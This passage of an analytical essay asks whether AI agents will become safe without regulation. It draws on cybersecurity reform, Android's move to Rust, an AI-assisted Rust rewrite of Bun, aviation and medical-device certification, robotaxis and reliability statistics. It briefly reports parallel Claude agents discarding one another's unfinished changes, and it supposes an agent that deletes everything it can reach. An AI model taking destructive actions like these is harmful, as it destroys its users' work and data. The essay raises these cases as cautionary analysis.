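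Alternatively, reform may accumulate slowly, with setbacks. The pipeline directives survived a change of president. The FCC adopted rules on reporting data breaches in 2016, Congress struck them down in 2017, and the FCC adopted similar rules in 2023 that cover accidental disclosures as well as theft. A court upheld the new rules in 2025, but more than 20 Republican lawmakers were still asking judges to overturn that decision in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Lawmakers, AGs Want FCC Data Breach Case Reheard* (2026). In Europe, a 2016 law on the security of essential services led to a stricter one in 2022 and then to the Cyber Resilience Act.

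The three reversals are weaker evidence of decay than they appear, because they are not independent. One administration made them all within about a year, and most of the reforms it reversed came from its predecessor. The reversals may reflect one election more than what usually happens to safety rules, and another election could change the direction again. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the incoming majority plans to scrutinise the cuts at CISA. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was already preparing to fill those posts in September.

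A handful of cases also can't show that the incidents caused the reforms. These five are well known partly because governments responded to them. The Equifax breach exposed the data of far more Americans than the OPM theft, but Congress did not pass a general data security law in response. Some reforms were also under way before the incidents. The government's standards agency published its recommended practices for secure software in April 2020, eight months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds attack, so vendors might eventually have had to promise to follow them even without the attack.

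Reform still seems better described as slow accumulation, with large losses along the way. The method of reform partly explains the difference. A president or regulator can act within weeks, but a successor can undo the work almost as fast. Legislation takes years and is harder to repeal. The pipeline directives are the exception, perhaps because the petrol shortage was so visible and the rules became more flexible after operators complained.

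An AI agent that halted a payment system would be at least as visible as the pipeline shutdown, so a government would probably respond quickly. To prevent such an accident, governments would have to make reforms after smaller ones, which would attract much less attention. Reform has usually taken seven years or more. That can be fast enough if the danger grows slowly, but it would be too late if companies give agents control of critical systems within two or three years.

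## Before-and-after measurements of pledges and memory-safe languages

Some vendors have made their products more secure without a law requiring it. Google did so with Android, its phone operating system, and published figures on memory errors from before and after the change. Memory errors are a major source of vulnerabilities in programs written in older languages such as C and C++.

### How a memory error works

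A program stores its data in numbered slots in memory. Suppose a program sets aside eight slots for a username and uses the next slot to record whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no. In C, nothing stops the program from copying a nine-character name into the eight slots. The ninth character then replaces the 0 in the next slot. If the program treats any value except 0 as yes, the user is now an administrator.

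Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Attackers look for places where text they control can spill into data the program relies on. In the worst cases, the spill changes which instruction the program runs next, and the attacker can take over the computer. In another common memory error, a program gives back slots it no longer needs but later uses them again, when they may contain something an attacker put there.

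Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that uses memory after giving it back. The finished program also checks that each position is inside the list, and stops if it isn't. The nine-character name would then cause an error message or a crash instead of making someone an administrator. Programmers can bypass some of the protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

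Memory safety protects people from attackers better than from accidents. It can stop a program before an attacker takes over the computer, but if the computer crashes as a result, that is still a failure, though a less harmful one. CrowdStrike's outage began when its software read past the end of a list. A memory-safe language would have stopped the read, but stopping a program inside the core of Windows might have crashed the computers anyway.

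The *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows, issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls them "unforgivable defects" because manufacturers already have effective ways to prevent them. Memory-safe languages such as Java have been popular since the 1990s, but they gave programmers too little control to write the core of an operating system. Rust, a memory-safe language with a first stable release in 2015, offers about as much control as C++.

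### Android's vulnerabilities before and after

The Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Google had reported 35% for 2022. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Memory vulnerabilities can fall as a share of the total just because other flaws become more common, so their number matters too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory vulnerabilities for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024. Combining these counts with Google's percentages gives a rough estimate of the number of other vulnerabilities.

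| Android vulnerabilities | 2019 | 2024, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 |
| Other kinds | about 70 | about 114 |
| Total | about 293 | about 150 |

Memory vulnerabilities fell by 84%, while other kinds apparently rose by more than half. This is evidence that the improvement was real, because reports of the other kinds should also have fallen if researchers had stopped searching Android for flaws. Some researchers may have switched to other flaws because memory errors had become harder to find, but that would also suggest a real improvement. Google says memory errors tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities, so Android's overall risk probably fell by more than the total number of vulnerabilities suggests.

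Vander Stoep also compares Rust with C and C++ by the number of memory vulnerabilities per line of code. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an "unsafe" block of an image-handling program. Google fixed it before release, and another layer of protection in Android would have made it unexploitable.

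One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, and most of the Rust code is young, so people have had less time to search it. But even if Google had found only one in ten of the memory vulnerabilities in its Rust code, their true density would still be 500 times lower than in C and C++.

### Why new code matters more than old code

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google left the old code largely alone, apart from fixing bugs, and concentrated on writing new code safely. This works because people gradually find and fix the flaws in code that nobody is changing. If λ is the average time a flaw survives, the share of flaws left after t years is roughly

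share left = e^(−t/λ)

Google uses 2.5 years for λ in its simulation. After five years, about 13.5% of the flaws remain, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in free software in 2022, the ratio is 3.4.

Suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year to a product, and each lasts 2.5 years on average. The product will settle at about 250 flaws, with about 34 of them in code more than five years old. Rewriting all of that old code in Rust would remove those 34 flaws, but programmers would keep adding 100 a year. If they instead wrote all new code in Rust and kept fixing flaws in the old code without rewriting it, the product would have about 34 memory flaws after five years.

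One weakness of the formula is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that have been found, so the true average could be longer. The old PHP flaws that became known in 2026 show that a few last much longer than 2.5 years. A vendor that stops adding flaws could still have a dangerous one left, especially now that AI models make old code easier to search.

Google also measured its own success, which gave it a reason to present the results favourably. It made other improvements at the same time, and acknowledges that efforts to make its unsafe code safer may have contributed to the decline. There is no comparison version of Android that kept using C++. However, the large fall occurred in the one kind of flaw that the new languages prevent, so they probably had a lot to do with it.

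Using Rust may even have saved Google money. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's Android developers. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers had to undo the Rust ones about a quarter as often as the C++ ones. Programmers may have kept some of the hardest work in C++, which would exaggerate the difference. But if safer code is also quicker to produce, a vendor has a reason to write it even when customers can't judge security.

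### The secure-by-design pledge

In 2024, CISA tried to persuade other vendors to improve voluntarily. Its secure-by-design campaign promoted the principle that the maker of software, not its customer, should carry the work of making it secure. In May, 68 companies signed a pledge to work towards seven goals within a year:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication
- reduce the use of default passwords
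- reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability, such as memory errors
- get more customers to install security patches
- let outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of being sued
- publish serious vulnerabilities promptly, with their causes
- help customers find evidence of intrusions, for example by providing logs

CISA describes its *Secure by Design Pledge* for business software as voluntary and not legally binding. Companies that sign only have to make a good-faith effort and can choose which products to improve, and CISA does not check whether they follow through. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had originally planned firmer commitments but compromised after software executives resisted.

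By November 2024, 248 companies had signed the pledge. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, estimated in The Record's interview *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 15 reports had shown concrete progress. CISA did not plan to remove companies that did nothing. Cable argued that keeping them on the list would let the public see which companies had failed to report. This might help with the market for lemons, but only if buyers read and understood the reports.

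Few companies showed buyers their progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 companies, but CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from only ten. Others may have published reports that CISA didn't include. Bugcrowd, a security company that signed the pledge, complained after six months that many other signers had yet to show any public progress.

Some of the reported changes were substantial. Fortinet began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates, and Snowflake, which stores companies' data, announced that it would block logins that use only a password. But Snowflake had another reason to act, because criminals used stolen passwords in 2024 to take data from many of its customers. The reports can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. The best-documented improvement, Google's work on Android, began five years before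 the pledge.

CISA planned to have an outside organisation assess the companies' progress, but no organisation appears to have published an assessment. Cable left in January 2025, and the programme's other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations that April. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they continued the work at a non-government institute and launched their own software safety organisation in November 2026.

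CISA has kept promoting the idea, and in June 2025 it published advice on memory-safe languages with the National Security Agency. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes an August 2026 review, which found that 41.5% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. The catalogue includes older flaws and covers companies that never signed the pledge, so this isn't a test of the pledge, but it does suggest that most vendors have not followed Google's example.

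### Why Microsoft needed a second campaign

Microsoft has run two large security campaigns. In 2002 it paused work on Windows features to retrain staff after the early worms. It began the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after the intrusion into American officials' email.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the new campaign, and calls the campaign the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. A columnist had already mocked a similar claim in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products as it did in 2002. Stopping development is a better sign of commitment than a large number of engineers, since it means giving up something customers would pay for, but it is not necessarily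 a better way to find flaws.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly there and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft set these objectives and judged its own progress. The objectives also describe completed work rather than a fall in successful attacks.

Microsoft probably had to start again partly because its business had changed. The 2002 campaign dealt mainly with flaws in Windows, which ran on customers' computers. The 2023 intruders used a key to Microsoft's own cloud service, so making Windows harder to break would not have stopped them. Microsoft had also spent the years in between competing for cloud customers, and Anderson's model predicts that vendors in that situation will put speed first.

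Microsoft may instead have lost interest in security once worms stopped embarrassing it. The review board's criticism of its security culture fits this, but a company can neglect a new product without forgetting what it learned about an old one. In either case, self-correction did not carry over from one product to the next. AI companies replace their agents far more often than Microsoft changes its business, so a vendor could fix one agent's bad behavior and then give its successor new powers that lead to different bad behavior.

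### Who moved first

Large companies that run their own platforms have made many of the best-documented improvements, which supports the idea that vendors fix problems when they bear the cost. Google has to repair Android's flaws and send out the patches, and it switched to memory-safe languages partly because managing memory errors was becoming more expensive. A cloud company has to clean up after an intrusion into its own computers, whereas a vendor whose software runs on customers' machines can leave most of that work to the customers.

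However, large platform companies also have more money, more skilled engineers and more products that can benefit from a new tool, so they would probably move first even if their incentives were no better than anyone else's. Self-interest did not produce all the tools they used, either. Rust was developed at Mozilla, which belongs to a non-profit foundation, and Google could adopt it without paying for its invention.

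### When rewriting becomes cheap

Small companies may soon be able to make similar changes, because AI has greatly reduced the cost of rewriting a program. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Its developers kept fixing memory errors one at a time. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate the code into Rust in 11 days.

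*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from Zig. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig's patterns should translate into Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and continued until all of Bun's existing tests passed.

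The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand, with no time for new features or security fixes. "We never would've done that," he writes. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since corrected. About 4% of the code is still in "unsafe" blocks.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code, its programming agent. He therefore has an interest in making the project look good, but Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code. The purchase also meant that Bun's crashes harmed its owner's product.

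In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disputes the reason for the rewrite. He blames Bun's bugs on too little engineering effort and points to TigerBeetle, a Zig project whose developers took the time to remove their bugs. He also asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to check a million lines of new code when they missed so many bugs in the old code. This objection is good for ordinary mistakes but weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler checks for many of them whether or not the tests do.

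Bun's rewrite may be harder to repeat in other projects. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three requirements: an engineer who knows the code well, very thorough tests and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many old programs, including some of the most vulnerable, have poor tests and no one left who knows the code well.

Cheaper rewriting still weakens one excuse for insecurity. Suppose memory errors cost a vendor $300,000 a year. A $165,000 rewrite that removed them would pay for itself in about seven months. If the errors cost the vendor only $20,000 a year because its customers bear the rest, the rewrite would take more than eight years to pay off. The vendor might reasonably leave the code alone, even though rewriting it would save its customers a lot of money.

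The next few years should therefore help distinguish between two explanations for persistent insecurity. If the main obstacle was the cost of repairs, many vendors with good tests should now move to memory-safe languages. If they don't, the more likely explanation is that they bear too little of the losses from insecure software. Vendors' behaviour in 2026 can't settle this yet, because Bun is a single case with unusually favourable conditions.

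### Limits that do not depend on care

Rust protects a program even when its programmer is careless, and AI agents need similar safeguards. About two minutes into Bun's main translation run, copies of Claude that shared a set of files began interfering with one another's work by using commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes. Sumner told them never to use those commands, which worked but depended on the agents obeying.

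Later, some of Bun's tests could have used up the computer's resources. Sumner decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and made the operating system limit how much memory and processing power the tests could use. The computer still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

A limit of this kind prevents only the mistakes that its designer has thought of and can define exactly. A compiler can detect that a program uses memory after freeing it, but no tool can detect recklessness in general. A storage system can still enforce a narrow rule that an insurer might require, such as a ban on deleting backups, no matter how careless the agent is.

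## Comparison with software regulated for safety

Software doesn't have to be unreliable. Airliners depend on it, and it rarely fails dangerously. When CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed Delta's business computers in July 2024, the computers that fly the airline's aircraft kept working. Flight-control programs are safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill or injure. The computer scientist John Rushby (2015) wrote in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, the written description of what the software should do.

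### How aircraft makers get software approved

The maker of a new type of aircraft has to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design is safe before an airline can fly it in the US. Engineers list the ways the aircraft's systems could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the highest acceptable probability for each class. The class also determines how strictly the maker has to develop the software involved under DO-178C, a set of industry guidelines.

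| Class of failure | Worst effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
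| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough guesses that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They thought severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and blamed a tenth of them on the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that those systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

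1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA does not treat the result as a forecast of the accident rate. Meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no aircraft maker can demonstrate by testing that a system fails only once in that time. Instead, makers combine parts that are unlikely to fail together. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures affect both computers, perhaps because they run the same faulty program, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate. The FAA therefore requires engineers to look for shared causes. Separately, it requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely.

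According to the FAA, DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence a maker should produce. It sets no failure rate for the software itself. At level A, programmers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. They also have to test each condition in a decision separately. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. The tests must show that reverse thrust works when both conditions are true, and is blocked when either one alone is false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

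Someone other than the developer has to check much of this work. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 33 objectives that require an independent check at level A and 8 at level C.

Rushby points out that the guidelines never explain why meeting their objectives should make software safe. The main evidence that they work is aviation's good record, which is less relevant to new kinds of software.

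### Reporting failures and grounding aircraft

An airline has to notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, immediately after a crash or a flight-control malfunction. Manufacturers have to report certain defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of confirming them. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report near-misses confidentially to NASA. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which bars the affected aircraft from flying until they are fixed.

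Regulators used this power in 2025. On 30 October, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots on a flight from Cancún to Newark. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes official investigation records. Airbus suspected the software design of the computer that controls the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. EASA, the European regulator, attributes the weakness to a software update. In the worst case, the elevators could have moved far enough to break the aircraft apart.

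On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and the European and American regulators made the repair compulsory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 aircraft in the US might have needed it, at a labour cost of $255 each. The larger cost was keeping aircraft on the ground during the busy Thanksgiving weekend. Airbus (2025) reported that, of around 6,000 aircraft potentially affected worldwide, fewer than 100 still needed the repair by 1 December.

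The FAA made the repair compulsory 29 days after the incident, whereas governments took 7 to 19 years after a warning to impose new cybersecurity duties. The comparison is a little unfair because the FAA already had the power it needed. Still, a reform that gives a regulator standing powers can shorten the response to every later incident by years.

The incident also shows that a dangerous fault can get through certification. Experts still disagree about whether solar radiation or a switch between computers triggered the incident, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Three injured passengers allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot glitch, which, if true, would show that even the aviation industry can miss a warning.

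### Medical devices

The best-known case of deadly software is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine that is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died. Earlier models had hardware locks that stopped the beam from firing at full strength with the wrong settings, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this. If an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the machine could deliver a huge dose while the screen showed the correct treatment. The previous model had the same bug, but its hardware locks prevented any harm.

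Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents, reported that one therapist saw about 40 minor malfunctions on some days. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, while the manufacturer insisted that an overdose was impossible. Users of AI agents could become just as used to dismissing warnings.

The Therac-25 was already a regulated product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the manufacturer sell it on the grounds that it was similar to earlier machines. Hospitals did not have to report such accidents until Congress passed a law in 1990.

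The FDA now requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest devices, but most devices of moderate risk still need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since 1997, makers of both kinds of device have had to document what a design should do and test whether it does. They usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury linked to a device.

These rules didn't make devices secure against attackers. In 2017, the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US because someone nearby could have changed their settings by radio. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have had to provide security updates and give the FDA a list of each device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Older devices are exempt unless the maker changes them enough to need a new approval.

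This comparison is fairer than one between an airliner and an office computer because the same regulator oversaw the same products. It suggests that safety rules mainly reduce the failures they cover. However, no attacker is known to have killed a patient through a pacemaker, so manufacturers also had less reason to worry about security.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case to reconcile with trust in certification. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

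The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on older 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor wrongly reported a dangerously steep angle, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

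MCAS did what its requirements specified, so its failure was the kind that Rushby had said DO-178C does not cover. The guidelines are for checking that software meets its requirements, not that the requirements are safe. Boeing had made its crucial mistake earlier, when it classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that in a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

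The FAA missed the error partly because it left Boeing employees to approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of Boeing's employees approve designs on its behalf. Late in development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far, but did not fully explain the change to the FAA's engineers. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of this, the pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing was competing with a new version of Airbus's A320, and had promised one airline $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

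The response to the first 737 MAX crash was weak. The FAA told pilots how to deal with the fault but let the aircraft keep flying, although it estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Investors did not force a repair either. Boeing's shares fell about 7% on the day of the crash but reached a record high four months later, nine days before the second. The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash, later than regulators in China and Europe did, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

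These crashes show that certification isn't enough to make software safe. I don't think they refute the comparison with aviation, because investigators documented specific departures from the regulatory process. Boeing misjudged the hazard, people who worked for Boeing checked the assessment, and the FAA didn't use its power to ground the aircraft after the first crash. Without such evidence, blaming bad regulation would be an excuse that could be made for any crash.

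The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each steep climb, and can't overpower the pilot. Congress also tightened certification in 2020, and in its 2024 guidance the FAA tells aircraft makers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond.

### Did regulation make aviation safe?

Aviation could have become safe for reasons other than regulation. Aleksandar Bauranov reports in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that aircraft makers themselves asked for federal standards in the 1920s, because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Stunt pilots, whose 179 accidents in 1923 killed 85 people, opposed regulation. Congress sided with the makers in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft.

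This history partly supports the optimists, since fear of losing customers did make companies want safety. But the companies evidently didn't think they could win the public's trust on their own. A careful manufacturer couldn't stop careless pilots from scaring passengers away, and most passengers couldn't tell a safe aircraft from a dangerous one.

Bauranov puts the number of fatal accidents per 100 million miles at 100 at the end of the 1920s, 10 in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. The first drop followed the new law, but also better engines, metal aircraft and radio navigation. Bauranov adds that flying is now another 1,000 times safer, which seems too high. US airlines fly about 8 billion miles a year and had three accidents that killed passengers between 2010 and 2025. That is about 0.0025 per 100 million miles, or 40 times lower than in the 1970s. These rates also include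 crashes caused by weather and pilots, so they are weak evidence about software in particular.

Deaths in aviation are highly visible, which probably explains much of the effort companies and governments have put into preventing them. But public anger often affected safety through regulation. After a famous football coach died in a 1931 crash, the US government began publishing accident reports. A 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people and led to the law that created the FAA. Injured passengers can also sue companies and recover losses that victims of a payment failure often can't.

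Flight software is also easier to get right than most software. An elevator computer has one narrow job, and an A320 had a list price of about $100 million, so Airbus could spread the cost of careful development over expensive products. Makers can also take years to fix some faults, while a software vendor couldn't wait that long to fix a vulnerability that attackers were exploiting. Boeing found a fault in the 737 MAX's navigation software in 2024 but doesn't expect to fix it until 2028 (AirPro News, *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028*, 2026). The FAA decided that the fault was not a safety risk (Comoglio, *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review*, 2026).

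Comparisons within aviation rule out some of these explanations. Delta bought both its flight computers and its office security software, so a careful buyer was not enough to make a product reliable. Air traffic control also affects passengers' safety, but the FAA runs its ground systems itself and approves them through a different process. *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop* (Stan, 2026) reports that a communications outage at all 22 US air traffic control centres stopped departures for hours in November 2026. Officials saw no sign of an attack, and the FBI was reportedly examining a software update. However, there is less need to make ground systems as reliable as flight controls, because controllers can keep aircraft on the ground when those systems fail.

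No one can separate all these causes with the available evidence. My best guess is that regulation made a large difference, mainly by forcing every company to adopt precautions that the better ones already wanted. It might achieve less in an industry where customers care less about safety or products change every few months.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the AI systems closest to this model, because they have one main task and their crashes are hard to hide. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor find that market success among four companies was strongly correlated with safety. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise and Uber took more risks, and both left the business. Tesla has also been aggressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to judge how that will affect the company.

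Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports their description. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes how the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time lost the history it needed to predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision but waited one second because Uber wanted to reduce sudden braking for false alarms. A vendor that makes its agent ask fewer questions before acting accepts a similar risk.

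Uber had no safety management system or dedicated safety manager for its self-driving tests. After California revoked its licences, Uber chose Arizona partly because the state regulated lightly. A company can respond to a strict regulator by moving somewhere else.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The software did not detect her underneath, and the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, lost its operating permit and eventually closed.

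Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused the difference in success, and they may be right, but four companies are a small sample. Their explanation also relies on a regulator. They say the loss of its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, and that the threat of losing one restrained the other companies. Their account is better evidence for light regulation combined with competition than for self-correction.

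Bauranov found that companies often repeat one another's failures. Eight months after the Cruise accident, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, scraping five parked vehicles. Other robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

Bauranov gives these incidents as examples but doesn't say how often they happen, and similar accidents can have different causes. Waymo's overall record is good. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, its researchers found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers. By February 2026 its cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, compared with about 2.2 for human drivers at the average US rate, but two deaths are too few for a useful comparison.

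Bauranov's evidence is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Customers and regulators may reward the safest company even though its engineers don't learn enough from a competitor's accident. The US road safety regulator can order a recall of vehicles that share a defective design, but can't make every robotaxi company test for a dangerous behaviour that one of them has discovered. Its crash reporting rules also leave out near-misses. Bauranov wants Congress to give the regulator powers like the FAA's, but the regulator lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

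### What a general-purpose agent lacks

A general-purpose AI agent lacks several features that help make airliner software reliable.

| Airliner software | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|
| Has a fixed set of functions, so engineers can list how each might fail | Does whatever its users ask, with whatever tools they connect |
| Engineers can trace the code to written requirements | Much of its behaviour comes from training, which engineers can't trace in this way |
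| Has backups designed to fail independently | A second copy of the same model is likely to make the same mistakes |
| Needs approval for important changes | The vendor can replace the model overnight |
| Has trained pilots ready to take over | Often works while nobody is watching |
| Airlines and makers have to report serious malfunctions | Users in the US have no general duty to report accidents |
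| The FAA can ground every affected aircraft | No US agency has a comparable power to stop everyone using a faulty agent |

Congress doesn't need better technology to create a reporting duty and a power to suspend faulty agents. The other differences are harder to remove. A company could make an agent more like flight software by allowing it only a few commands, such as looking up a booking and changing its date. Engineers could then list most of the ways the agent might do harm. But many customers buy a general-purpose agent because they don't want to specify its tasks in advance.

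The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would be easier to apply to AI agents, because it doesn't require knowing how often an agent makes mistakes. A bank could assume that its agent will one day delete everything it can reach, and store backups where the agent has no access. The bank would then lose its records only if something else also went wrong.

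## Reliability statistics for attacks and for accidents

Software may be insecure only because people attack it. Attackers search for a flaw until they find one, whereas accidents involve no such search. If the harm a reckless AI agent causes is more like an accident, decades of insecure software may be weak evidence about how safe agents will become.

Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes accidents from attacks using two imaginary computers. "Murphy's computer" suffers random errors and mistakes, and engineers have learned a lot about writing programs that withstand them. "Satan's computer" contains an intelligent opponent who wants things to fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". On this view, the sceptics have applied evidence about deliberate attacks to a question about accidental failures.

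Reliability growth statistics help show how much difference the attacker makes. Reliability growth is the rise in a system's mean time to failure (the average time it runs before failing) as people find and remove its faults.

### Why large programs improve slowly

Suppose a program has one fault, which causes a failure in one of every 1,000 random tests on average. The fault has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. In general,

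chance that fault i survives t tests = e^(−E_i t)

where E_i is the chance that a single test triggers the fault. This falls so quickly that a heavily tested program ought to be nearly perfect. But when E. N. Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s, he found that the failure rate fell only as k/t, where k is a constant. Twice as much testing merely halved it.

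Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain how faults that disappear exponentially can add up to such a slow improvement. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, published a similar result, and their argument is easier to follow. A fault can cause failures after t tests only if it has survived them, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

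E_i × e^(−E_i t)

The table shows this contribution for three faults after 1,000 tests.

| How often a test triggers the fault | Chance that it survives 1,000 tests | Expected failures per million further tests, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 368 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

After testing for time t, testers have almost certainly removed any fault that often causes failures, and a very rare fault adds little to the failure rate. The largest expected contribution from a single fault is 1/(e × t), or about 0.37/t, and comes from a fault with a failure rate of E_i = 1/t. A program that started with N faults therefore can't have an expected failure rate above N/(e × t). As testing continues, people remove the faults that currently cause most of the failures, and rarer faults then cause most of those that remain.

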